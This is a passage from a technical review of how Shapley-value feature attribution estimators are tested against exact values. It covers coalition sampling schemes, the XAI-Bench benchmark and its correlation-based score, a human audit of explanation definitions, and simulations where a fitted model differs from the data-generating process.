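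The errors in the table also leave out an error that all four methods share. Aanes compares them with the exact method, a full enumeration fitted to the 1,000 simulated rows, although the known Gaussian distribution would have given the true values. The study therefore doesn't show how close the enumeration is to the truth. By a rough calculation, the slope for a coalition of one feature has a standard error of about 0.01 with that many rows, far more than any difference in the table.

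Full enumeration also reaches its limit soon after this point. Aanes's machine, with 64 gigabytes of memory, could not handle more than about 21 features. The speed of full enumeration also depends on using linear regressions, which are too simple for most fitted models.

### Artificial games

To isolate the error from sampling coalitions, researchers can define a game with a formula instead of fitting a model, so that the value of every coalition is known exactly. With around ten players, they can compute the exact Shapley values by enumerating all coalitions.

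Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) used such games in *SurrogateSHAP* to test a method for crediting the people who supply training images to an image generator. The players are contributors rather than features, but the estimation problem is the same. The method samples coalitions, fits boosted decision trees that predict a coalition's value from its members, and computes the trees' exact Shapley values with TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP's failure on dependent features doesn't matter here, because an absent player is a zero in the input and there is no distribution to estimate.

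They tested games with 10 or 11 players in three forms. The first is additive, with a random weight for each player. The second passes the same sum through a curve that flattens out, so extra players add less and less. The third adds interactions before the flattening:

$$v(z) = 3\tanh\Bigl(\tfrac13\bigl(0.25 + \textstyle\sum_i w_iz_i + 1.5z_0z_1 - z_2z_3 + 0.8z_4z_5 + 2z_0z_2z_4\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is in the coalition and 0 otherwise. The team averaged the errors over 60 trials and expressed them relative to the size of the exact values.

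In the additive game, Kernel SHAP was accurate to about 14 decimal places. SurrogateSHAP was far less accurate because it uses trees, which can only approximate a sum in steps. In the game with interactions, SurrogateSHAP was more accurate, with an error of 0.010 at 512 coalitions compared with 0.085 for Kernel SHAP. In the flattened game without interactions, SurrogateSHAP improved more slowly than Kernel SHAP but eventually became more accurate. The team also added a player who contributes nothing, and the credit SurrogateSHAP assigned to this player shrank toward zero as the sample grew.

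These numbers favor SurrogateSHAP somewhat. A game with ten players has only 1,024 coalitions, so doubling the 512 draws would have been enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. Lu and colleagues also sampled with replacement. Under the kernel weights, about 200 of the 512 draws would go to the 20 coalitions with one or nine players, about ten draws each. The repeats add no information in a game without noise, and current versions of Kernel SHAP avoid them.

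Symmetry gives exact Shapley values for much larger games. Suppose 30 players produce $v(S) = |S|^2$. They are interchangeable and share a total of 900, so each has a Shapley value of exactly 30, which can be found without evaluating a billion coalitions. Knowing this value makes it easy to check a sampler that adds players in random orders and averages each player's contributions. The player in position $k$ adds $2k-1$, which has a standard deviation of 17.3 over random positions. After 100 orders, the standard error of each player's estimate is 1.7, about 6 per cent of the true value.

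*Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) tested this sampler on a game with seven data sources as players and all 128 coalition values stored. With 3,000 random orders, the largest error among the seven values was typically 0.00086. Two of the sources have identical exact values, so any ranking of them by sampled values is due to chance, however large the sample. Feature rankings based on sampled values have the same problem whenever two features are nearly tied.

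### Which coalitions to evaluate

Several recent schemes get more accuracy from the same number of coalitions. One of the simplest is paired sampling, which evaluates each drawn coalition together with its complement, the set of all other players. For the game $v(S) = |S|^2$, subtracting the complement's value leaves $|S|^2 - (30-|S|)^2 = 60|S| - 900$, which is additive. A regression on complete pairs therefore returns exactly 30 for every player once the sample contains enough different coalitions. The same cancellation works for any game whose interactions involve at most two players at a time, but not for interactions among three players, like the last term in the formula of Lu and colleagues.

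Sampling coalitions without replacement avoids repeats. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) gives an estimator that samples this way. It is correct on average at any sample size and exact when the sample includes every coalition.

Sampling with replacement also makes the regression weights random, because each coalition is weighted by the number of times it was sampled. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) changes the weights to reduce this randomness. In its simulations and real-data examples, the new weights gave uniformly more accurate estimates of conditional Shapley values and required fewer coalitions. Using fewer coalitions matters most for conditional values, because estimating $v(S)$ takes far more computation than choosing $S$.

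The kernel probabilities aren't ideal either. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) draws coalitions according to their leverage, a standard measure of how strongly a data point can influence a regression. For this regression, a coalition's leverage is $1/\binom{M}{|S|}$, so every size is equally likely. With 20 features, coalitions of size 1 or 19 make up 11 per cent of the draws, compared with 30 per cent under the kernel weights. Combined with pairing and sampling without replacement, this method consistently beat the optimized Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package, which already uses both. The advantage was largest when the number of features was large relative to the number of sampled coalitions, or when the coalition values were noisy.

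Theory suggests that the number of features matters less than the count of coalitions would imply. For a related estimator that also makes every size equally likely, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) derives the bound

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_j) \le \frac{\max_S v(S)^2}{m}\cdot\frac{2(M+1)}{M}\Bigl(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1M\Bigr).$$

Going from 10 to 30 features raises this bound by only 28 per cent, while the number of coalitions grows about a millionfold. But the Shapley values get smaller when more features share the same total. If $v$ runs from 0 to 1 and there are 30 features, the average value is 0.033. With 10,000 coalitions, the bound only guarantees a standard deviation below 0.029, almost as large as the average value. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound.

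It is hard to name a best scheme from these results, because Lu and colleagues compared their trees with Kernel SHAP and another tree-based method but not with leverage sampling. The ranking also depends on the game, as the additive game shows.

### When the reference is itself an estimate

With many features, researchers often have no exact Shapley values, so they use estimates from a long sampling run as the reference. Noise in the reference counts as error for every method. In the two-feature example, a perfect estimator scored against a reference with 100 draws per coalition would appear to have an average error of about 0.05 for $\phi_1$.

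Fan and colleagues test their faster method against Kernel SHAP estimates, which they treat as the ground truth. On four real data sets, the average correlation between the two methods ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 for explanations of single predictions. The lower figures could reflect errors in either method. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) uses the leading term of an approximation for large numbers of players as its reference. Three estimators came closer to this reference as the number of players grew, as the theory predicts, but this doesn't measure how far they were from the exact values in a game of a given size.

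Sampling error matters less when the sampled values are used as training data. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to output Shapley values by fitting it to noisy estimates. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average of its targets, so the noise cancels out over many examples if the estimates are right on average.

In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained a network built on TabPFN to estimate Shapley values from a table of features and predictions, without access to the model that made the predictions. For training data, they generated hundreds of thousands of data sets from random causal graphs, fitted a small neural network to each, and computed that network's Shapley values. They computed these values exactly when there were few features and sampled random feature orders otherwise. They also varied the approximation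 method and the random seed so that ExplainerPFN would not learn the quirks of one estimator.

Varying the estimator can't correct an error that all the estimators share. The ExplainerPFN paper defines its target with a conditional expectation, but SHAP software usually fills in unknown features from background data, so the training values are probably marginal. If so, ExplainerPFN learned to predict marginal values, and better sampling would only have brought its predictions closer to those values, not to the conditional ones.

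Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 real data sets, using exact SHAP values as the reference. For random forests, the correlation with these values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44, and accuracy tended to fall as the number of features grew. Noise in the training values is unlikely to be the main reason. Two models can make identical predictions on a data set and still have different Shapley values. For example, $2x_1 + x_2$ and $3x_1$ have different marginal Shapley values even when the two features are always equal. A method that uses only the predictions has to give both models the same explanation, even if every value in its training data was exact.

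## XAI-Bench: ranking explanation methods against exact Shapley values

Nearly all the estimators compared so far are designed to estimate some kind of Shapley value. Many popular explanation methods aren't, although they also give one number per feature for each prediction. *XAI-Bench*, a public benchmark released in 2021, tests both groups against exact Shapley values. Most of its developers worked at Abacus.AI, a machine learning company that shares the code on GitHub as abacusai. A user picks a simulated data set, a model, an explanation method and a score, and the library runs the test.

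The developers' own experiments included six main methods:

- SHAP is the official software package from the developers of Kernel SHAP, and treats features as independent.
- SHAPR is a Python version of the empirical estimator of Aas and colleagues.
- LIME perturbs the case many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs near it.
- MAPLE also fits a local linear model, but uses an ensemble of trees to decide which training cases count as neighbors.
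- L2X trains a neural network to pick the features that carry the most information about the model's output.
- breakDown fixes features one at a time, choosing the one with the largest effect on the prediction at each step, and credits each feature with the change it makes.

As a baseline, the team also scored weights drawn at random from a standard Gaussian distribution.

### A score without units

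LIME's weights and Shapley values need not be on the same scale, so the MAE between them would mean little. The benchmark's score for closeness to the exact values, GT-Shapley (short for ground-truth Shapley), is a Pearson correlation instead. For one prediction, with a method's weights $w_j$ and true conditional Shapley values $\phi_j$, it is

$$\text{GT-Shapley} = \frac{\sum_j (w_j - \bar w)(\phi_j - \bar\phi)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (w_j - \bar w)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\phi_j - \bar\phi)^2}},$$

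where the bars mark averages over the features. Subtracting the averages removes any constant that a method adds to all its weights, and the denominator removes their scale. A score of 1 means that the weights lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the true values, and random weights score about 0.

Suppose three features have true values of 3, 1 and −1. Doubling every attribution leaves the score at 1, and several other errors also go unnoticed:

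| Attributions | GT-Shapley | MAE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1 (true values) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6, 2, −2 | 1 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 9 |
| 5, 1, −3 | 1 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 3 |

In the third row, the last feature appears to raise the prediction when it really lowers it. The second and third rows violate the efficiency axiom because their sums are wrong. The fourth satisfies it but exaggerates the differences between features. The attributions in the last row are the closest to the true values, but they get the lowest score.

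With two features, the correlation score is always 1 or −1 unless a method gives both the same weight. In the earlier example, where the features had a correlation of 0.8, the marginal values were 2 and −1 and the conditional values were 3.2 and −2.2. The marginal values get a perfect score of 1 against the conditional ones despite an MAE of 1.2. XAI-Bench also defines a squared-error score that would reflect all of these errors, but its main results use the correlation score.

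### Five correlated features

In the main experiment, the features are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The generating function is

$$\sin(x_1) + |x_2| + x_3^2 + e^{x_4},$$

rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A fifth feature has no direct effect. The team trained a small neural network on 1,000 rows, explained its predictions for 100 more, and repeated the experiment ten times.

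Besides GT-Shapley, the team computed four scores that don't involve Shapley values:

- Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's weight and how far the expected output moves when that feature becomes unknown.
- Monotonicity takes the features in order of weight and checks how often the changes in output follow the same order.
- ROAR makes a similar check, but retrains the model without the removed features.
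- Infidelity is the squared gap between the change in output that the weights imply and the actual change when the inputs are perturbed. Lower is better.

| Method | GT-Shapley | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | ROAR | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.053 |
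| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.432 | 0.019 |
| Random weights | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.114 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.365 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.329 | 0.126 |

SHAPR's lead over SHAP on GT-Shapley is expected, because the true values here are conditional. SHAPR also benefited from tuning. XAI-Bench tried four bandwidths and chose 0.4, while the other methods mostly ran at their default settings.

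breakDown has the worst GT-Shapley score and the best monotonicity score. The team's explanation is that breakDown picks features greedily by their effect on the output, which suits a score that checks the order of those effects. But monotonicity barely separates the methods at all. Random weights score 0.525, LIME scores less than that, and breakDown's lead over SHAPR is smaller than the standard deviation of either score across the ten repetitions. A different winner on this score is weak evidence that the methods have different strengths.

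breakDown's GT-Shapley score of −0.127 is also odd. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the order in which breakDown fixes the features makes no difference, and its attributions equal the marginal Shapley values. The generating function here is such a sum, so breakDown should score close to SHAP's 0.810 on a network that had learned it well. The network may have learned some interactions, but they would hardly push the score below zero. A fault in how the benchmark ran breakDown or read its output seems at least as likely as a weakness in the method.

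Higher correlation between features generally made the explanations less faithful. When the generating function was linear and the features independent, most methods had faithfulness scores above 0.9, but LIME's score dropped by as much as 90 per cent when the correlation reached 0.99. MAPLE was more robust on the nonlinear functions but did much worse when the fitted model was a decision tree. Researchers still use the benchmark, and Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods and reported that MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based ones at high correlation. They found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. LIME's performance declined most as the number of features grew, and exact methods became infeasible with more than ten features. They recommend repeating every test with several random seeds.

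### A plus sign in the covariance formula

In describing how the benchmark computes its true values, the team gives the conditional covariance of the features as

$$\Sigma_{11} + \Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}.$$

The plus should be a minus, as in the formula given earlier and in lecture slides from the University of British Columbia. For two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the correct conditional variance is 0.75. The printed formula gives 1.25, which would mean that learning one feature makes the other more uncertain. The description repeats the plus in its formula for mixtures of Gaussians.

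The scores come from the code, so a misprint in the text would not affect them. If the code contains the same error, its effect would depend on the model. For a linear model, $v(S)$ depends only on the conditional mean, and the formula for the mean is correct. For a model containing $x_3^2$, the expected value of that term is the squared conditional mean plus the conditional variance, so the error would make it 0.5 too high when one other feature is known. Anyone who programs the test from the text would need to change the sign.

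### Whether LIME can fairly be marked against Shapley values

LIME was not designed to estimate Shapley values, so its score of 0.711 may partly reflect that it measures something else. In its simplest form, LIME reports slopes, which describe how the output changes as a feature increases. For the model $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, the slopes are 3, 2 and 1 everywhere. If the features are independent with mean 0, the Shapley values at the point $(-1, 1, 2)$ are −3, 2 and 2. A method that returned the exact slopes would have a GT-Shapley score of −0.87 at this point. LIME's usual settings for tabular data reduce this problem. They divide each feature into ranges and measure the effect of being in the same range as the case, which is closer to a contribution.

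L2X is at a greater disadvantage. It only selects features, so the team turned its selections into weights by letting it pick one feature, then two, and so on, and counting how often it chose each. These weights are never negative. If the true values are 3, 1 and −2 and L2X ranks the features correctly by size, its weights are 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6, and the score is 0.40. If the last value were +2, the same weights would score 1. Another reason for L2X's poor results, according to the team, is that it had 1,000 training samples here, while the original method used a million.

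In their survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions. SHAP depends on a value function, and LIME on a perturbation distribution that determines which inputs count as near the case. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed" when two disagree. Disagreement is common. In a comparison they cite of six attribution methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

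Comparing LIME with Shapley values is still defensible. Lundberg and Lee derived Kernel SHAP from LIME by finding the regression weights that make its solution equal the Shapley values, so someone who wants Shapley's axioms can ask how much they lose by using LIME's own weights. GT-Shapley doesn't isolate that loss, because its true values are conditional and LIME, like SHAP, normally perturbs features without regard to their dependence. But it does test whether LIME's output can stand in for conditional Shapley values, which matters because people often read the two kinds of bar chart in the same way. It doesn't show that LIME's explanations are worse in general. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) instead score LIME, SHAP, SHAPR and MAPLE against the known terms of additive models, which avoids building Shapley values into the test.

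### Simulated copies of wine and forest fire data

The generating functions above are far simpler than most real problems, so the team also built simulated versions of two real data sets. One contains 4,898 wines with 11 measurements each and a quality rating from 0 to 10. The other has 12 features and records the area burned in forest fires. The procedure was the same for both:

1. Scale every real feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and compute the covariance matrix.
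2. Draw new rows from a Gaussian distribution with that matrix.
3. Give each new row an outcome based on the real rows most similar to it, using a nearest-neighbor model. A simulated wine gets its rating from the real wines it most resembles.

Because the copy's features have a known distribution, the team could compute true Shapley values for any model trained on it. For a decision tree trained on the wine copy, SHAPR scored 0.945 on GT-Shapley, SHAP 0.825, LIME 0.745 and MAPLE 0.685, much as before. ROAR gave a very different order, with MAPLE first at 0.818 and SHAPR last at 0.549, well below the 0.698 for random weights. The team didn't report SHAPR for the forest fire copy, where SHAP had the highest GT-Shapley score, 0.870, followed by MAPLE with 0.804 and LIME with 0.779.

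The team measured how closely the copies resembled the originals using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The features had an average divergence of 0.20 for wine and 0.17 for forest fires, and the outcomes had divergences of 0.23 for wine and 0.15 for forest fires. The team considers this a good fit, which seems generous, because two bell curves of equal width have a divergence of 0.20 when their centers are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. The measure also compares one feature at a time, so it can't detect differences in how the features depend on each other.

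The second check, which the team ran for wine, is closer to the copy's intended use. They trained a linear model, a decision tree and a neural network on the real data and again on the copy, then explained both versions on the same real test cases. SHAP's explanations of the two versions differed by a mean squared error of 0.028 for the linear model, 0.047 for the tree and 0.028 for the network. The team calls these errors low, compared with 1.988 for random explanations. That comparison is not very informative, because the squared difference between two independent draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2, whatever the data.

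It would be better to compare the error of 0.028 with the size of the attributions. If the ratings were also scaled to variance 1 and the 11 features were roughly independent, the squared attributions of a linear model would average at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The error would then be at least 30 per cent of that average, so explanations from the copy could differ noticeably from those for the original.

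A Gaussian copy keeps the averages, variances and correlations of the features but loses everything else about their distribution. Rainfall, for example, is never negative and is often exactly zero, but a Gaussian copy spreads it symmetrically around its average and includes negative amounts. Clusters disappear too, as do dependencies that are stronger among high values than among low ones. These patterns separated the estimators in the experiments of Aas and colleagues. A copy can therefore show how methods handle the correlations in a real data set, but their ranking on the copy may differ from their ranking on the real data. The Gaussian estimator performed best on Gaussian simulations but not on the real abalone data.

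The team acknowledges that simulated data almost certainly differ from real data, and presents this as a trade-off for knowing the true values. It recommends using the benchmark to develop methods and find their failures quickly, then using real data to test the explanations on people. Because explanations are meant for people, the team regards human trials as the only foolproof way to evaluate them.

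### Whether scores predict usefulness to people

The April 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which found that no Shapley definition improved people's decisions, also tested whether common benchmark scores predict what people think of an explanation. Five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and 25 of the 37 were already familiar with Shapley explanations. The participants reviewed cases from five data sets, covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud.

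For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the raw feature values. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences generated from those values. They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The software also recorded the time taken. Each participant saw different definitions in random order and in the same layout, without knowing which was which.

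The definitions differ in how they fill in the unknown features. Besides marginal and conditional values, the study included two fixed baselines (zero and the average), values drawn uniformly from each feature's range, and a "joint-marginal" version that draws every unknown feature separately. Of the last two definitions, one uses counterfactual cases that would have received a different prediction, and the other ("filtered conditional") uses real cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

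The table shows the effects on people as odds ratios, alongside two of the automatic scores. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each explanation with no explanation, while those for clarity compare it with the average explanation. Sparsity measures how far the attributions concentrate on a few features, and the best possible rank is 1. Insertion AUC is higher when the model's certainty recovers quickly as features are restored in order of importance.

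| Definition | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Sparsity, average rank | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 3.97 | 0.88 |
| Average baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 4.39 | 0.83 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 5.25 | 0.76 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 4.40 | 0.75 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 4.98 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 5.68 | 0.77 |
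| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 5.17 | 0.77 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 0.95 |

None of the effects on accuracy was statistically significant, but they could still be moderate. For conditional values, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio of about 0.68 to 1.44. If a person is right in 70 per cent of cases without an explanation, that range corresponds to 61 to 77 per cent with one. The evidence on confidence is stronger. Conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent, with no sign of better decisions.

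The automatic scores did not match participants' clarity ratings. The filtered conditional version had the sparsest attributions and the highest insertion AUC, but participants tended to find it confusing. The zero baseline came second on both scores and had the lowest clarity rating. Joint-marginal values, which participants found clearest, had unremarkable scores. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested the relationship case by case, allowing for case difficulty and the participant's experience. No standard score was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. They recommend reserving such scores for debugging.

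The approximations complicate the comparison between definitions. A neural network produced the attributions for each definition, and the researchers checked them against Kernel SHAP with many samples. They describe the match as close, but for conditional values the two methods agreed on the most important feature only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for marginal values and 90 per cent for the zero baseline. The chart for conditional values may therefore have ranked the wrong feature first in more than a third of cases. Such errors could partly explain what participants thought of that definition.

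The audit used real data, so it could not include GT-Shapley. Its findings apply more directly to scores like the benchmark's faithfulness, which also check how the output changes when features are removed, but they are indirectly relevant to GT-Shapley. Switching from marginal to conditional values can change an explanation more than replacing a good estimator with a slightly better one, yet switching to conditional values had no detectable effect on accuracy. Raising GT-Shapley from 0.81 to 0.93 would therefore probably not help people much in a task like this one, where they see only the top four features and already have the model's risk score. A direct test would give people explanations with small and large errors, measured against the same exact values, and compare their decisions.

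## When the fitted model differs from the process that made the data

Tests that take their true Shapley values from the fitted model, such as the comparison by Olsen and colleagues, can't show whether that model learned the generating function. Other simulations compare explanations of a trained model with effects built into the data. In these simulations, a large error can come from the estimator, the model, or both.

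### Accurate predictions from the wrong weights

Suppose the generating function is $2x_1 + x_2$, as in the earlier example, and a model learns $1.7x_1 + 1.3x_2$. At $(1, -1)$, the marginal Shapley values are 1.7 and −1.3 for the model, and 2 and −1 for the generating function. An estimator that returns 2 and −1 is therefore wrong about the model, even though it matches the generating function, and the correct output is 1.7 and −1.3.

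The problem is hard to detect from the model's predictions. If the features have a correlation of 0.8, the predictions differ from the generating function by $0.3(x_2 - x_1)$, which has a variance of 0.036. The function has a variance of 8.2, so the model captures 99.6 per cent of that variance even though it gives $x_2$ 30 per cent too much weight. Coefficient errors of this size are common in small samples. With 30 training rows and noise of variance 1, least squares estimates each coefficient with a standard error of about 0.3, and when one estimate is too low, the other tends to be too high.

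Conditional values are less sensitive to this kind of error at typical points. At $(1, 1)$, the wrong weights change the marginal values from $(2, 1)$ to $(1.7, 1.3)$, but the conditional values only from $(1.6, 1.4)$ to $(1.54, 1.46)$, because conditional values split much of the credit between correlated features. At the unusual point $(1, -1)$, the conditional and marginal values are all off by 0.3.

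More data would correct these weights, but it can't fix a model that has the wrong form. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, simulated the function $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4x_5$, where $x_3$ is Gaussian and $x_4$ and $x_5$ are coin flips coded as 0 or 1. They then fitted a linear regression, whose coefficients with unlimited data would be 1.25 for $x_3$ and zero for $x_4$ and $x_5$. For a case with $x_3 = 2$ and $x_4 = x_5 = 1$, the marginal Shapley values of these three features are 5.83, 2.08 and 2.08 under the generating function, but 2.5, 0 and 0 under the regression.

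Fryer and colleagues also propose a way to detect such a gap without knowing the generating function. They measure the distance correlation between a group of features and the outcome, which is zero only if the two are independent, and use Shapley's formula to divide it among the features. They then repeat the calculation with the model's predictions in place of the outcome and compare the results. In their simulation, the predictions depended too much on $x_3$ and too little on $x_4$ and $x_5$. When they added the product $x_3x_4x_5$ to the regression, the differences were no longer significant. The check works on real data, but it applies to a whole data set and can't correct the explanation of a single prediction.

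### Neural networks trained on known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained networks on data with known effects and tested a wide range of attribution methods on them. The data came from

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_{12}\, g(X_{12}) + \varepsilon,$$

with independent features and noise of variance 1. The function $g$ was a straight line, a line with bends, or a function with jumps. In other runs, the features were binary or had four categories. Four features had a weak effect ($\beta = 0.1$), four a medium one (0.4) and four a strong one (1). For each setting, the team trained 200 networks on samples of 2,000 cases and explained 1,000 test cases.

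The function is additive and the features are independent, so the true Shapley value of feature $j$ is $\beta_j g(x_j)$ minus its average, under both the marginal and the conditional definition. For each feature, Koenen and Wright computed the Pearson correlation between the true effects $\beta_j g(x_j)$ and the attributions across the test cases. GT-Shapley in XAI-Bench instead compares the features within one prediction. A correlation across cases does not depend on the scale of each feature's attributions, so it would not detect the wrong weights in the worked example, where $1.7x_1$ correlates perfectly with $2x_1$. It can detect noise and effects with the wrong shape.

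The paper shows the correlations as box plots, which support the following ranking:

| Methods | What they compute | Correlation with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Slope of the output | Around zero for continuous features, strongly negative for binary ones |
| Gradient × input | Slope times the feature's value | High for linear effects, moderate for nonlinear ones |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Change from one reference case | High, especially for strong effects |
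| DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Average change from many reference cases | High, and usually the best for weak and medium effects |

Weak effects were the hardest to recover, even for the good methods. In the linear version, the four weak features together account for only 0.7 per cent of the outcome's variance. The networks had an average $R^2$ of 0.81, and noise limits any model to about 0.82. A network could therefore make no use of the four weak features and still have an $R^2$ close to that limit.

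Koenen and Wright expected this result, because an explanation method can detect little of an effect that the network has barely learned. They can't tell how much of the loss is due to the networks, since they didn't compute each network's own exact Shapley values, which would have required evaluating 4,096 coalitions per case. But all the methods explained the same networks, so any differences between methods must come from the methods themselves. A loss shared by all the methods probably comes largely from the networks.

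Plain gradients fail for another reason. A linear effect has the same slope in every case, so the slope can't show how the feature's contribution varies from case to case. Gradients did much better in a separate test with 20 features, only half of which affected the outcome. For linear effects and categorical features, the plain gradient separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly. A method that can't measure contributions can therefore still be good at finding which features matter.

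The team concludes that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects from different baselines. For example, if a feature $x_2$ adds its own value to the output, and its mean and current value are both 2, gradient × input gives it 2, while its Shapley value is 0. This explanation fits the simulated data well, but the simulations had no interactions or correlated features, so the networks' weight was unlikely to shift from one feature to a similar one, the way it did in the worked example.

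### One hundred random models

*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) compares attributions from fitted models with attributions from the models that generated the data. Its method explains why an output changed between two dates, for example why a person's credit score rose. Both the person's features and the scoring function may have changed, so the method treats the function as a player in the Shapley game, along with the features.

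Suppose the output is one feature times its coefficient. The feature rises from 1 to 2 and the coefficient rises from 2 to 3, so the output rises from 2 to 6. The feature's share of that increase is its change times the average coefficient, $1 \times 2.5 = 2.5$. The function's share is the change in the coefficient times the feature's average value, $1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$. If an analyst estimates the coefficients as 2.2 and 2.8, the feature's share is still 2.5, but the function's share is only 0.9. Errors in the two fitted models can cancel in one share and add up in the other.

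The team generated 100 ground-truth models at random, some linear and some polynomials of degree 2 to 4 with interactions. Each had one to five features and coefficients between −5 and 5. For each date they drew 2,000 cases, computed the outputs, and fitted a linear regression and an XGBoost model. Attributions from both fitted models were close to the true ones when the ground truth was linear, but the errors varied widely when it was a polynomial.

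The result for linear regression on linear data is trivial, because the description mentions no noise, and without noise least squares recovers the coefficients exactly. The XGBoost result is more informative, since a tree ensemble has to approximate a straight line in steps. The errors are larger for polynomials partly because the study reports the mean absolute error without dividing by the size of the attributions, and $x^4$ has a standard deviation of 9.8 when $x$ has a standard deviation of 1.

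### Taking the truth from the generating process

Some studies avoid model error by having the estimators explain the generating function itself. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* does this in three of its four main simulations. It measures the importance of features across a population, with the value function

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr),$$

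which is the part of the output's variance that the features in $S$ can explain. One of the generating functions is $x_1 + x_2^2 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_5$. If the features are independent with variance 1, the four terms have variances of 1, 2, 1 and 1. Each product's variance is split equally between its two features, so $x_1$ receives 1.5 of the total of 5, or 30 per cent, and $x_2$ receives 50 per cent. $x_3$ and $x_5$ receive 10 per cent each.

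In the fourth simulation, the outcome is yes or no, and the estimators explain an XGBoost model fitted to 20,000 cases. The outcome's log odds follow the same function as in one of the other simulations, so the true percentages are the same. Comparing the two simulations gives a rough idea of how much error the fitting adds. The table shows the surrogate-tree method's squared error as a fraction of the squared true values.

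| Correlation parameter | Explaining the generating function | Explaining the XGBoost model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00073 | 0.00136 |
| 0.4 | 0.00036 | 0.00170 |
| 0.9 | 0.00019 | 0.00131 |

Fitting the model made the error two to seven times larger, but it remained small. At 0.9, the error for the XGBoost model corresponds to about 4 per cent of the size of the true values. Treating the features as independent produced an error of 0.16, or about 40 per cent, even without a fitted model. With this much data, using the wrong value function caused far more error than imperfect learning. However, the percentages don't capture every model error, because they stay the same when a model shrinks all effects equally.

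The September 2026 study *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* also explains the generating function, but its value function depends on the outcome as well as the model. The value of a coalition is the negative of the expected squared error when the model knows only those features:

$$v(S) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \bar f_S(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

Here $\bar f_S$ averages the model over the marginal distribution of the missing features. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a linear model learns the coefficient $b$ where the true one is $\beta$, the feature's Shapley value is $\beta^2 - (\beta - b)^2$. Under the variance-based definition it would be $b^2$. With independent features, the model $1.7x_1 + 1.3x_2$ from the worked example gives:

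| Importance of | Generating function | Fitted model, by variance | Fitted model, by prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | 2.89 | 3.91 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1.69 | 0.91 |

Because the fitted model overweights $x_2$, the feature looks more important than it should when importance means influence on the predictions, and slightly less important than it should when importance means usefulness for predicting the outcome, even if both importance values are estimated without error.

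The study simulates hospitals or monitoring stations that record different features. One site has 300 complete records. Three others have 2,000 records each, and each lacks a different pair of the ten features. Another 5,000 cases have all the features but no outcome. The study computes the reference values from all 1,024 coalitions of features, using 50,000 separate cases. FUSHAP, the study's own method, starts from the site with complete records and uses the other sites to reduce random error without filling in their missing features.

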